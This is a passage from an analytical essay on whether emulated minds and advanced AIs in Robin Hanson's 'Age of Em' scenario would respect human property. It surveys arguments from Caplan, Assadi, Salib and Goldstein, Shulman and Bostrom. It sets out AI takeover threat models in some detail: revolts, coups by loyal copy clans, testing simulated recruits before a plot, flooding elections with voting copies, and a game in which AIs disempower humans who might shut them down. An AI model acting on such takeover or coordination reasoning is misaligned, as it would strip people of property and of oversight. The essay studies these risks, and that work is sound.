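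In a short assessment at Econlib, Caplan wrote that humans would stay in charge of politics and business as long as emulations were robot-like. If emulations had human psychology, he expected them to do terrible things to the first humans they met. Much of his disagreement with Hanson's book depends on which kind they would be. When Caplan checked five random pages, he judged 80% of the content wrong. Hanson counted 63%, and attributed half of that to Caplan's assumption that emulations would be like robots.

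There is little evidence that employers could get workers as docile as Caplan imagines, though they would prefer obedient ones. Hanson found no data on what buyers paid for docility in slaves. Buyers in the American South did pay more for artisan skills and for a guarantee that a slave would not run away. In personality research, docility tends to go with neuroticism, which lowers productivity in most jobs today. Firms could screen thousands of candidates for people who were both brilliant and obedient. But they would be copying whole human minds they could not edit, and a person who was obedient at the start might not stay so through centuries of forced work. Hanson warned in 1994 that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise, because slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled.

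## Whether emulations would have reason to respect human property

Free emulations would have fewer grievances than enslaved ones, but they could still default on their loans and seize the computers, land and factories that humans own. They would soon outnumber humans and would do nearly all the work, including making weapons. Hanson has argued since 1994 that they might well leave human owners alone, because they would need the laws that protect human property to protect them from one another. His argument depends on several assumptions, though not on emulations liking humans.

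### Hanson's argument from shared law

In 1994 Hanson compared an uprising of uploads to short people revolting against tall people, or to children refusing to repay student loans or fund their parents' Social Security. Most societies contain many groups that could take over if their members acted together, but these groups rarely try. Many short people have tall friends. Short people also know that if they kill the tall people tonight, the blond people might be next, including those who are short.

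Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations. Hanson therefore recommended integrating uploads, so that they borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. He advised against banishing them to space or the seas, and against taxing them especially heavily.

In "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson extended the argument to robots of every kind. His students had told him they wanted future robots to be weak and short-lived, while experts at a workshop wanted robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. He argued that people choosing a foreign country to retire in look for low prices, people they know and little crime. They do not look for stupid, sickly inhabitants or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson expected humans to be in a similar position once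 robots are far more capable than people. He argued that humans will be safe if robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans.

In a passage that Hanson defended at Overcoming Bias, *The Age of Em* suggests that emulations may be reluctant to expropriate or exterminate humans if both rely on closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if emulations keep many direct social ties to humans. For example, a human pension fund and an emulation might hold shares in the same company. If a court cancelled the fund's shares, the emulation would have reason to doubt that its own were safe.

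The argument needs all of these premises:

1. Emulations use the same laws, courts and financial system as humans.
2. Those who could seize human property own something themselves, or depend on others who do.
3. Seizing it would make other owners fear for their own property.
4. That fear would cost the seizers more than they gained.
5. No group is strong enough to ignore everyone else.

Humans and emulations would plausibly share a financial system at the start, because humans would lend emulations the money for their computers. Their social ties look weaker, because humans would live far from the emulation cities and at a much slower pace. For a typical emulation, a one-hour phone call with a human sister would last about six weeks. The emulation could slow down for the call, but its colleagues would then live through six weeks without it. This is close to the separation Hanson warned about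 in 1994.

Whether emulations would profit from seizing human property depends on how much of all wealth humans own. If humans own 90% and emulations as a group own 10%, emulations would become ten times as rich by taking everything. In an economy that doubles every month, the seizure would have to stop growth for more than three months to cancel that gain. But suppose the human share has fallen to 3%, as in the earlier example where newcomers keep half of the growth for twelve doublings. Taking that share would make emulations only 3% richer, and they would lose more than that if the seizure stopped growth for a day and a half.

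On these figures, emulations' motive to seize human property is strongest early on, when humans own nearly everything. But humans would also be better able to defend themselves then, because they would still run the police and armies. The figures are less reassuring about small gangs, because a gang that kept the proceeds for itself could gain enormously from seizing 3% of the world's wealth, while most of the cost would fall on others.

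The last premise conflicts with Hanson's reply to Caplan about growth, in which he says the first city or nation to remove its obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Its rulers would then have much less reason to care whether owners elsewhere felt safe.

### Slow emulations as allies

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) suggests that retired emulations would have the same interests as human owners. He expects emulated minds to become less flexible with experience. After a subjective career of perhaps a century or two, they could no longer compete with younger minds and would retire. Like humans, they would then live at leisure, think more slowly than working emulations, and depend on their savings. Hanson notes that "we rarely kill our retirees and take their stuff", and he expects retired emulations to help humans promote stability.

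At 1,000 times human speed, a hundred-year career takes about five weeks of calendar time. Some emulations would retire within months of the era's start, and every worker with savings would expect to join them. Workers would therefore have a selfish reason to protect the property of people who don't work.

The retirees would be weak allies in a crisis. Fast plotters could finish a subjective year of preparation overnight, so a retiree living at human speed would learn of a coup as late as any human. Hanson also thinks emulation democracies would probably weight votes by speed, which would give such a retiree a thousandth of a typical worker's vote. Retirees could do more in quiet times, by lending only to stable cities or influencing younger members of their copy clans.

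Hanson adds that emulations could easily buy the rest of the Earth but would not bother once they had secured energy, raw materials and cooling for their cities. This is more reassuring about the land where humans live than about their investments, which are largely claims on the cities' computers and factories.

### Assadi's case for owners who produce nothing

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi makes a similar argument about AI in general and refers readers to Hanson's 2009 post. He proposes letting advanced AIs earn wages and own property, so that they have something to lose from a revolt. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, where Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil also work, so he shares their commercial interest in an optimistic conclusion.

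In Assadi's scenario, humans do no useful work. They own land and companies, possibly including the companies that make AIs, but not the AIs themselves. This is very close to Hanson's picture of human investors among free emulations.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not take everything in Alaska, which is worth roughly a trillion dollars excluding federal property. They have enough votes to amend the constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Some Americans would object out of sympathy, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that other owners would fear being next, and people who expect to lose what they produce stop working and investing. He cites the collapse of Russian output under war communism.

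Daniel Filan questioned the comparison with Alaskans when he interviewed Assadi on episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He argued that Alaskans produce things, would offer some resistance and are in much the same position as other Americans, while none of this would be true of humans who produced nothing in an economy run by much smarter AIs.

Assadi answered with a ranking by capability in which humans are at the bottom, followed by weak A-type AIs, better B-type AIs and very capable C-type AIs. All three types of AI work and own property. If the B and C types expropriated humans, the A types would see that they could be next.

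Filan thought it would be easy to draw a line that kept the A types safe. AIs could take property only from owners who do nothing useful, and the A types do at least some useful work.

Assadi replied that AI progress would continue and would one day make the A types as useless as humans, though they would still hold the property they had saved. A rule allowing the seizure of useless owners' property would threaten anyone who expected to become obsolete or planned to retire. Filan accepted that continued progress was plausible, though he could imagine it ending once AIs had reached the physical limits of efficiency.

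This reply applies better to emulations than to the AIs Assadi had in mind. He admitted he had no idea whether AIs would want to retire, but on Hanson's account emulations would have to, most of them within a few months of calendar time. A worker who voted to seize the property of those who do no useful work would soon be one of them.

However, those seizing property could take it only from owners with biological bodies, and a retired emulation would then have nothing to fear from the rule as written. Assadi considers the equivalent division between humans and AIs. He argues that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that future conflicts might well be between mixed coalitions. He thinks the division would become dangerous if humans enslaved AIs, because all AIs would then have a common grievance. This strengthens Hanson's advice against treating emulations as property.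 A firm that owned emulated slaves would expose all humans to the risk of a revolt while keeping the profits for itself.

Free emulations might still worry about precedent. If courts could cancel the property claims of everyone with a biological body, they could later cancel those of every emulation running below a certain speed. But this worry would deter them less than a rule that already protected their own retirement savings. Hanson's and Assadi's arguments would be much stronger if humans and retired emulations held their savings in the same funds, because it would then be hard to take from one group without hurting the other.

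Assadi and Filan also discussed AIs so advanced that they never expected to become obsolete. Assadi thought even these might hesitate, because weaker AIs could respond with a kind of general strike or demand higher wages. Filan imagined the top AIs doing 60% of the work and the weaker ones 40%. The top AIs could seize the weaker ones' hardware and run more copies of themselves on it, an advantage human conquerors never had. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to leave nothing worth seizing.

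A strike would probably be less effective among emulations, because employers could replace a striking clan with copies of the next best clan. Sabotage is a more serious threat, since the crowded cities would depend on constant power and cooling. Humans could use sabotage too, and Assadi notes that insurgents often do great damage to armies they cannot defeat.

Assadi does not claim that property rights would make humans safe. He put the risk of an outcome like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one AI, or one well-coordinated society of AIs, would very quickly surpass the rest of the economy and no longer need it. He also expects AIs to own most property eventually, and he thinks wars and revolutions will continue to cost some people their property, so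 an investor could lose everything even in a future he counts as a success.

### Why Salib and Goldstein need humans to stay useful

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, also want to give AIs property rights, but they expect peace to come from trade between humans and AIs. They model the relationship as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better:

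| | AIs ignore humans | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore AIs** | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 | 1,000 each |

For AIs, an attack means permanently removing humans from power. For humans, it includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. Each side does better by attacking, because it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because humans already want to disempower or destroy them and no penalty could be worse.

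The article *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both, and a side that attacked would lose the gains from future trade. In the game above, peace would have to be worth more than 5,000 to each side to remove the gain from attacking first. Even above that value, each side would attack if it expected the other to.

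The proposal covers only moderately powerful AIs, which might lose a war. It also assumes that humans have something to sell. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein said a key question was whether humans could keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. Assadi considers this assumption the main difference between their proposal and his own, which works even if nobody wants to hire a human.

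Human investors in Hanson's scenario might still find work through comparative advantage, but at wages too low to live on, so emulations would lose almost nothing by giving up human labour. Humans would also supply capital, but this would protect them less than useful work would, because emulations that killed the owners of capital could keep using it, while emulations that killed workers would lose their labour.

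Treating all AIs as one player also leaves out their fear of losing their own property next, which Hanson and Assadi rely on. Salib and Goldstein think this assumption may be realistic for the first human-level AI, whose copies might have the same goals and act as a single decision-maker. Hanson expects about a thousand emulation clans competing with one another. If the clans competed over everything except what to do about humans, the two-player game would describe the danger better than his comparison with short people.

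### Caplan's calculation of cumulative risk

Emulations might respect human property for what feels to them like a long time and still seize it within one human year. In his first review of the book, at Econlib, Caplan pointed out that they would live through millennia in that year. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be about 40%.

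If the risk per generation is q, the risk over n generations is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 0.5%, the cumulative risk reaches 40% after about 102 generations. At 1,000 times human speed, Caplan's figure implies a new generation roughly every ten subjective years. If generations lasted 25 subjective years, there would be 40 in a calendar year, and the risk for that year would be 18%. If the era lasted two years with a 40% risk in each, the total risk would be 64%.

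| Length of a generation | Generations per calendar year | Risk after one year | Risk after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 subjective years | 10 | 5% | 10% |

Emulations have no natural generations, because each copy starts as an adult. The nearest equivalent may be a career of a century or more, as in the bottom row. But the 0.5% figure was only an illustration, and a longer generation leaves more time for something to go wrong. A clearer approach is to ask how much risk per subjective century would be acceptable. Keeping the total below 10% over two calendar years would require a risk near 0.5% per subjective century for twenty centuries, and few people would be that confident about any legal system.

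Caplan's formula assumes that the risk per generation stays constant. It could fall as the human share shrank and emulations gained less by seizing it. If it started at 0.5% and halved with each generation, the total risk would never exceed about 1%. The risk per generation could also rise as memories of human relatives faded and emulations came to control the police. If it started at 0.5% and doubled every ten generations, the total risk over 40 generations would be 53% instead of 18%.

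The formula also assumes that surviving one generation is no evidence about the risk in the next. But nobody knows how stable an emulation society would be. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that it is unstable, with a 10% risk of seizure in each generation, and otherwise there is no risk. The first generation's risk is still 0.5%, but the total risk can never exceed 5%. More generally, if 0.5% is the right average for the first generation and the true risk is unknown but the same in every generation, the total risk is lower than Caplan's formula gives.

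Filan raised a different kind of dependence in his interview with Assadi. He supposed that each AI, rather than each generation, had a 0.5% chance of trying to expropriate humans, and that one seizure would make others more likely. Assadi called this "somewhat concerning". With a thousand independent clans, the chance that at least one would try is over 99%, so human property would depend on whether the other clans stopped it. Assadi thinks AIs might police one another to protect the system they all use. Emulated police could at least act as fast as emulated thieves. But if other clans joined in after the first success, failing to stop one clan would be enough for humans to lose their property.

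In his reply, Hanson did not challenge Caplan's arithmetic. He said that Caplan had read more reassurance into the book than it offered. He thought it was right to tell readers about "a reasonable hope", but said he could give few guarantees. Caplan answered at Econlib (2016) that he was not asking for guarantees. His calculation implied that humans would probably be wiped out about a year into the era, and he asked whether the calculation was wrong and, if so, why.

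In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, published later that year, Hanson partly concedes the point. He names wars and revolutions among emulations as probably the main long-run risk to humans, and notes that a few millennia of history might fit into a few calendar years. Caplan expected emulations to be docile and was not worried about robots wiping out mankind. He used the calculation to show what followed from Hanson's assumption that emulations would be like people.

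### How bad Hanson thinks human extinction would be

Caplan also asked Hanson to rate several futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). According to Econlib (2016), Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never build emulations or any other AI and eventually go extinct naturally. He gave 5 to one in which they reach the emulation stage and have a decent chance of continuing. If biological humans went extinct a year later, he would lower the score only to 4.9.

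Caplan was appalled that Hanson treated imminent human extinction as a minor drawback of progress. He thought extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, however many emulations survived. Hanson answered in the comments that losing a tenth of a point was "a HUGE harm", because the total value of the future is huge. In another comment, he compared Caplan's view to the belief that only creatures made of particular atoms matter.

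These scores measure how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is. But they affect how human investors should read Hanson's forecast, because he could consider the emulation era a great improvement and still expect it to end badly for them. His enthusiasm is therefore not evidence that their property would be safe.

### Whether much stronger minds would respect property

Some critics doubt that human property law would restrain much more powerful minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, responded to Trammell and Patel's essay by comparing a legal claim on such minds to a card reading "I OWN YOU" waved at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, saw no reason to presume that property would survive changes this large, since historically it had not.

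Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) develops this objection by arguing that property always depends on power held by its owner, a state or some other organisation, and that much more capable AIs would overturn the present system of power. Many AIs might uphold property rights among themselves, but humans would not be parties to their agreements. Lermen compares human contracts to the marks that dogs leave on trees. Even an AI that nominally respected ownership could find a legal way to get people to sign everything away.

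In the comments, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that property could survive, as one possibility among many. If developers succeed in making AIs follow their instructions, he said, the new economy could grow out of the old one. Rich people and officials would want to preserve the existing order, and nobody would have time to replace it. Hanson's scenario relies on similar continuity, because emulations would start by taking existing jobs in existing firms.

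Assadi argues that the more able need not take property from the less able, since Amazon does not take it from a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he may understand nothing about how Amazon works. However, both are subject to a government that is stronger than either. The seller would be less secure if Amazon employed the police and judges, and emulations would probably fill most of those jobs.

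An emulated lawyer would understand a contract as well as the human it was copied from, and would need contracts to hire, borrow and save. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of unusually conscientious people, with personalities near the range of human variation. They would be faster and more numerous than humans, but each would think roughly like a very able person. Human owners could therefore appeal to habits, loyalties and fears that an alien mind might not have.

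But human psychology does not by itself protect property. Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers generally expected good hunters to share their meat, ridiculed or ostracised those who refused, and sometimes killed them. He treats secure property as a solution to a coordination problem rather than a human instinct. If he is right, emulations who worked for subsistence wages could have ordinary human reasons to resent rich people who did nothing. As copies of people, emulations would also share common political hostilities. Many of the wars and expropriations Assadi discusses came from hatred or ideology rather than sensible calculation, and he suggests that an AI that only wanted money for paperclips might be safer than one with such hostilities.

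Emulations could also test whether others would join them in a way that human plotters cannot. Hanson's comparison with short people works partly because no short person can be sure that the others will join in. Filan suggested that being able to simulate other people accurately would greatly improve coordination, and Assadi said he would gladly test a possible business partner in a thousand simulated situations to see whether the partner would commit fraud. Emulations could run a saved copy of a possible recruit, ask it to join a revolt, watch what it did and delete it before approaching the original.

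## How emulations could override human owners through politics

If emulations could change the law, they could override human owners without a revolt. A government can legally tax owners heavily, let inflation reduce the real value of debts owed to them, or rewrite the rules of company ownership. Once officials no longer depended on human owners, the owners' position could also weaken without anyone intending to harm them.

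### What happens if every copy can vote

Suppose a country has 100 million human voters, who together own $50 trillion, and it gives every emulation a vote. As in the earlier example, an emulation costs $2,000 a year to run at human speed. A clan could make copies just to vote and run each one for an hour, which would cost about 23 cents per copy. With enough computers, it could add 100 million votes for about $23 million. If its candidates then taxed human wealth at 1%, they would raise $500 billion.

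Requiring voters to have existed for a year would help only a little. Running 100 million copies at human speed for that year would cost $200 billion, still less than half of what the tax would raise. Running them at a thousandth of human speed would cost $200 million. Emulations could also come to outnumber human voters without anyone setting out to buy an election. If the country began with a million working emulations and their number doubled every month, this would happen within seven months.

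Hanson concludes that "one em one vote works badly". He thinks weighting votes by speed would be feasible, but intrusive, because officials would have to monitor how fast every emulation ran. Since running costs rise in proportion to speed, a clan would gain no influence by splitting its computers among many slow copies, but it could still gain influence by buying more computers. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post on behalf of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked readers how democracy could work among copies, and one of them pointed out that weighting votes by speed would give more power to the rich.

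Another reader suggested dividing a person's vote each time they make a copy. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar rule in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They argue that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would probably change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". The table compares these rules for a country with 100 million human voters and a million emulations, descended from 1,000 people and running at 1,000 times human speed.

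| Voting rule | Emulation votes | Human share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 1 million | 99% |
| One vote per copy, if the same computers run copies at a thousandth of human speed | 1 trillion | 0.01% |
| Votes in proportion to speed | 1 billion | 9% |
| One vote per original person, divided among the copies | 1,000 | over 99.99% |

Dividing votes among copies would protect human owners best, but it would leave the country's most productive workers with a thousandth of a vote each. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) discusses whether to treat a clan as one person or as many. James Hughes, a bioethicist, suggested a two-chamber legislature, with one chamber representing personalities and the other bodies. Humans would control the chamber for personalities, and emulations could win the other by copying themselves. If each chamber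 could veto new laws, humans could block a new tax, but they could not on their own pass a law to close a loophole that cost them money.

Hanson's book also mentions markets in votes and citizenship. Such markets would favour human owners at the start, when they could outbid everyone else. If their share of wealth later fell to 3%, they could afford only a small fraction of the votes.

Humans would at first decide whether emulations could vote, and they might refuse. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median forecast that, ten years after the first digital mind, 30% of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate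 power. A government could follow this advice by granting emulations property rights but not votes.

However, human voters might keep full control of their own countries and still lose their investments. The computers and factories they owned would be in the emulation cities, whose governments would set the taxes. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate city politics. Human investors would be like foreign investors, who have to hope that local politicians want their money.

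### Taxes, inflation and company law

High taxes would hurt human owners surprisingly little during a boom. If emulations taxed away half of each month's growth in human wealth, the effect would be the same as if newcomers kept half of the growth. After twelve doublings of total wealth, humans would own only 3% of it but be 130 times richer.

The greater danger is that a tax might outlast the boom. While the economy doubled every month, a wealth tax of 30% a month would still let human fortunes grow by 40% a month. If growth then slowed to a few percent a year, the same tax would take about 98% of what humans owned within a year. Emulations with savings would have a reason to keep a general tax on capital low. But a tax only on owners with biological bodies, or on owners who lived outside the city, would not apply to them, and their only reason to oppose it would be the fear of being taxed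 next.

Inflation moves wealth from lenders to borrowers. At the start of the era, many emulations would owe money for their computers, and many of the lenders would be human. Inflation of 10% a month would cut the real value of a fixed debt by 68% in a year. Lenders could avoid most of this loss by linking repayments to prices. Shareholders would also lose less, because firms' assets would rise in price. People on fixed pensions would suffer most.

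Changes in company law could cost shareholders even more. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $1 each, and a new law lets its managers sell another 100 at ten cents each to shareholders who reply within a subjective week. For emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, that week lasts about ten minutes of human time. If emulations buy all the new shares, the company is worth $110 and each share is worth 55 cents. A human who missed the offer keeps all their shares but loses 45% of their value.

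Lawmakers might set such a deadline without intending to cheat anyone. According to *Rules*, a chapter of Hanson's book, the "reasonable person" whose expectations guide courts would probably be an emulation. To that person, a shareholder who answered a letter after one day would seem to have taken nearly three years. Emulated agents could reply in time, but owners would find them as hard to supervise as emulated managers.

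*Rules* also suggests that clans may form coalitions more effectively than families do today, so emulations would have to work harder to keep politics out of legal decisions. Hanson expects emulations to want good courts, because cheating would otherwise be profitable in a very competitive economy. A city that let managers cheat distant shareholders would also struggle to raise money from them. This would restrain a city that depended on human investors, but it would matter much less once most investors were local emulations.

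### Whether redistribution would help humans

Humans without enough capital would need support, and Hanson and Hughes disagreed about what a fair system would look like. They debated by email in 2006, after Hughes had called the scenario in Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a book. Hughes wanted a basic income, limits on copying, and government action to slow the transition if the economy started doubling every couple of weeks. Hanson replied that his essay was a forecast and that he did not oppose redistribution, but he asked whom Hughes would take money from and whom he would give it to.

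Who would be poorest depends on how one counts. The poorest individuals would be emulations from heavily copied clans, but those clans would be among the richest emulation clans. Unemployed humans would have far higher incomes than emulations, but many would be poorer relative to what they needed to live. Hughes answered that money should go from rich to poor, "regardless of their number or instantiation".

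Taken literally, this principle would work against human investors. The household with $80,000 a year in dividends would pay, and an emulation with a wage of $2,510 would receive the money. In 1994 Hanson recommended taxing emulations rather than banning them, and giving the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. He noted, as an emulation majority probably would too, that this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately.

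Hanson and Hughes both thought humans would have a weaker claim to help if they could become emulations and refused. Hughes compared them to disabled people who turn down a cure. The comparison is harsh for the first generation, because early scans would destroy the brain, which many people would regard as dying.

Hughes and Hanson disagreed more about limits on copying. Hughes thought such limits made perfect sense because only people who already exist have rights. Hanson thought creating lives worth living was good, so he saw preventing vast numbers of them as a drawback of any policy that greatly raised wages. He also doubted that governments could enforce such a policy. In his example, an emulation costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An owner who needs 10,000 workers could save $990,000 a year by secretly running copies of himself, who would not report him.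 Hughes expected cheaper surveillance to make enforcement affordable. They agreed that limits would require global governance.

Paying everyone the same basic income would avoid deciding who is poor, but copying would dilute it, as Bostrom warned. Suppose a government divides $10 trillion a year equally among a billion humans, so each receives $10,000. If emulations qualify too, a clan can make a copy, pay its $2,000 annual running cost from the copy's grant and keep the other $8,000. Copying stays profitable until there are four billion emulations and the grant has fallen to $2,000, too little for a human to live on in a rich country. A larger fund would support more copies, but the grant would still fall to $2,000. Shulman and Bostrom add that dividing the money according to how much it helps would be even worse for humans, because the same sum might buy a year of life for a digital mind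 or a day for a human.

Shulman and Bostrom see two ways to stop emulations from overriding humans through politics, which are to favour humans or to limit copying. Limits on copying are easier to defend than special privileges for humans. Shulman and Bostrom argue that governments would probably restrict human births as well if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Some digital minds might differ so much from humans that different treatment would be fair, but that would not justify treating emulations differently, because they have human minds. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

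They still think a compromise could suit both sides. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, digital minds would lose almost nothing and humans could still be very rich. How rich would depend on when the resources were divided. If humans owned everything at the start and the economy then doubled twelve times, 0.01% would be worth about 40% of their original wealth. After 24 doublings, it would be worth about 1,700 times their original wealth. Human owners would therefore be worse off if they accepted this offer early in the era.

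Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that keeping such a bargain would be the harder problem. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it. Humans couldn't write that wish into an emulation, but they could choose whom to scan. With only about a thousand successful originals, they could examine each candidate closely. They would have to do this before competition selected the most productive clans instead.

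### Superorganisms

A clan that could be sure of its own members' loyalty might be able to enforce such a bargain, or to break it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The argument has five steps:

1. A clan saves one emulation and puts copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, while also observing their software, until it knows their loyalties well.
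2. Every new copy of the saved emulation starts with the same loyalties.
3. Experience could change a copy's loyalties, so each copy works for a short time and then accepts deletion. A fresh copy of the same saved emulation takes its place.
4. Billions of these copies could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy. A country could have one for every other resident.
5. Because the copies all want the same things, they can act together without contracts or courts.

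Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would make their emulations willing to be deleted. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's projects.

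Superorganisms would also be more productive. Shulman estimates that using short-lived copies of a worker at her most alert might multiply output several times over on jobs that take less than an hour. When wages barely cover running costs, even a modest advantage lets a clan outbid its rivals for computers. A country that banned the practice would fall behind those that allowed it, as would a country that limited copying.

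This argument weakens Hanson's comparison with short people, who do not rise up, in part because no plotter can rely on the others. Suppose a coup needs the help of a thousand officers, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is less than one in 20,000. If the officers are all fresh copies of one emulation that has passed every test of loyalty to the plot, they will tend to make the same choice. If the chance that the tests were wrong about the emulation is 1%, the plot has about a 99% chance of staying secret. Copies in different situations might react differently, so the real figure would be lower, but still far higher than for a thousand separate people.

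Threats of sabotage would also deter a superorganism less. Shulman imagines a war in which the attacker wins but loses 90% of its population to retaliation. Self-interested individuals would see this as a disaster, but members of a superorganism might see it as little different from ordinary deletion, because they could replace the lost copies as soon as they had built new computers.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that keeping copies' values the same would cost more and achieve less than Shulman assumes. Among humans and other species, small groups such as teams and firms often enforce loyalty, but nations do so much less. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may drift along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive.

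Resetting copies would prevent this drift but also erase whatever they had learned. A clan might have no way to merge what thousands of copies had learned into a single mind, and an emulation that was good on average across all jobs could be much worse at each one than a specialist. Hanson also points out that evolution has long shaped people to work in loyal teams. Making them even more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

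Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. Before an operator makes a copy, the emulation can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its running costs. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, so applying the same rules within a clan would add little cost. He argues that Shulman has shown at most that emulation organisations would be somewhat larger than human ones, which is far from a single organisation running the world.

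Hanson's reply is persuasive about the economy as a whole, where workers have to learn and specialise, but weaker about police and soldiers. Many of their tasks are short and repetitive, and the clan could retrain and retest the saved emulation from time to time. *The Age of Em* itself predicts that short-lived copies would do most work and that rulers could put them in positions of high trust, which would make strong central government more feasible. Plotters also cannot ask a court to enforce an agreement to stage a coup, so shared loyalty would be most valuable for the kind of action that human owners have most reason to fear.

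The same methods could also protect human owners. Shulman notes that loyal copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution as well as a permanent dictatorship. Rival superorganisms could form joint inspection teams whose members watched one another and were regularly reset to saved states, so that neither side could use the inspections to spy. Human owners would want police whose loyalty to a constitution protecting property had been tested, and they would have to arrange this while humans still chose the police.

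### States that do not need human workers

Humans might lose influence even if no clan tried to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by slowly eroding human influence over society's main systems. Existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, even if the AI were not hostile and made no sudden leap in ability.

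A forum essay about AI and capital suggests why governments might let emulations override human owners. Since the industrial revolution, countries have needed educated, productive workers to compete, so treating people well has also made governments stronger. If machines did all the work and fighting, schools and hospitals would no longer give a government this advantage, and strikes and mutinies by humans would no longer threaten it. The essay urges people to secure their governments' goodwill while they still have leverage, and adds that only about 13% of people live in liberal democracies.

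Governments support people whose work they don't need. Shulman and Bostrom mention the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family as minorities that most people accept protecting despite the cost. But pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Working emulations would expect to retire as slow emulations, which need no food or hospitals, so they wouldn't have the same personal stake in supporting humans.

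Emulations would remove the leverage humans get from work as much as other AI would. Human owners would still have their capital, and the essay expects countries and companies to compete for investors. People without capital would therefore be neglected first, and owners later if their share of wealth became too small to matter.

Emulations would also differ from AI because they would be workers with human needs for security and fair treatment. Governments would still have to keep productive people content, but those people would be emulations. Human owners would benefit from some of what governments did for these workers, such as providing reliable courts and stable money, but not from all of it. Humans would also need clean air and farmland, which an emulation city would have little use for.

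Speed makes a larger difference, because a change that took emulations three centuries would take less than four months of calendar time. Emulations might experience it as a slow series of small reforms, while humans would see their position collapse between two elections. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Hanson's scenario depends less on that assumption, because it begins after cheap emulations have arrived, and their politics could change quickly even if technology did not.

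### Fuller's comparison with protected species

In a review of *The Age of Em* that Hanson quotes, the sociologist Steve Fuller suggests that humans might end up like protected species. Fuller reads Hanson as expecting benevolent emulations to keep humans in a kind of sanctuary, with fairly painless lives but little power to change their condition. Citing how humans treat other primates, he warns that as emulations changed, they might find human needs as hard to understand as people find the needs of apes, and so become negligent. He suggests that Hanson consider a "zoopolis", in which the law formally includes other species in the political and economic order.

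Hanson answers that he imagined humans as retirees who share financial, legal and political institutions with everyone else. Nobody would forbid them to do anything, but limited money would encourage them to move away from emulation cities. On this view, humans would keep their ordinary legal status and so would not need a special one. That status matters to investors because it lets them sue, whereas an animal in a sanctuary has a place to live but cannot sue the people who run it.

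Fuller also doubts that society would divide neatly into humans and emulations, because many people might become mixtures of the two. Giulio Prisco, commenting on the Hanson-Hughes debate, expected people to combine bodies, copies and software freely. A mixed population would make it harder to single out biological owners for taxes or exclusion. Hanson has little hope for such mixtures, because he thinks biological hardware has too many disadvantages to compete.

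Hanson sees some reason for emulations to feel close to humans. He says that when people imagine stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter, only about half think the person who comes out is still them, but when they imagine having just come out, nearly everyone thinks they are the person who went in. People identify more with their past than with their future, so emulations should accept humans as their own kind more easily than humans would accept emulations. Hanson concedes that with enough change, emulations could come to see humans more as humans see animals, even if both still spoke the same language. He thinks humans should worry most about what follows the emulation era, when change could be even faster.

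## What history shows about rich groups without power

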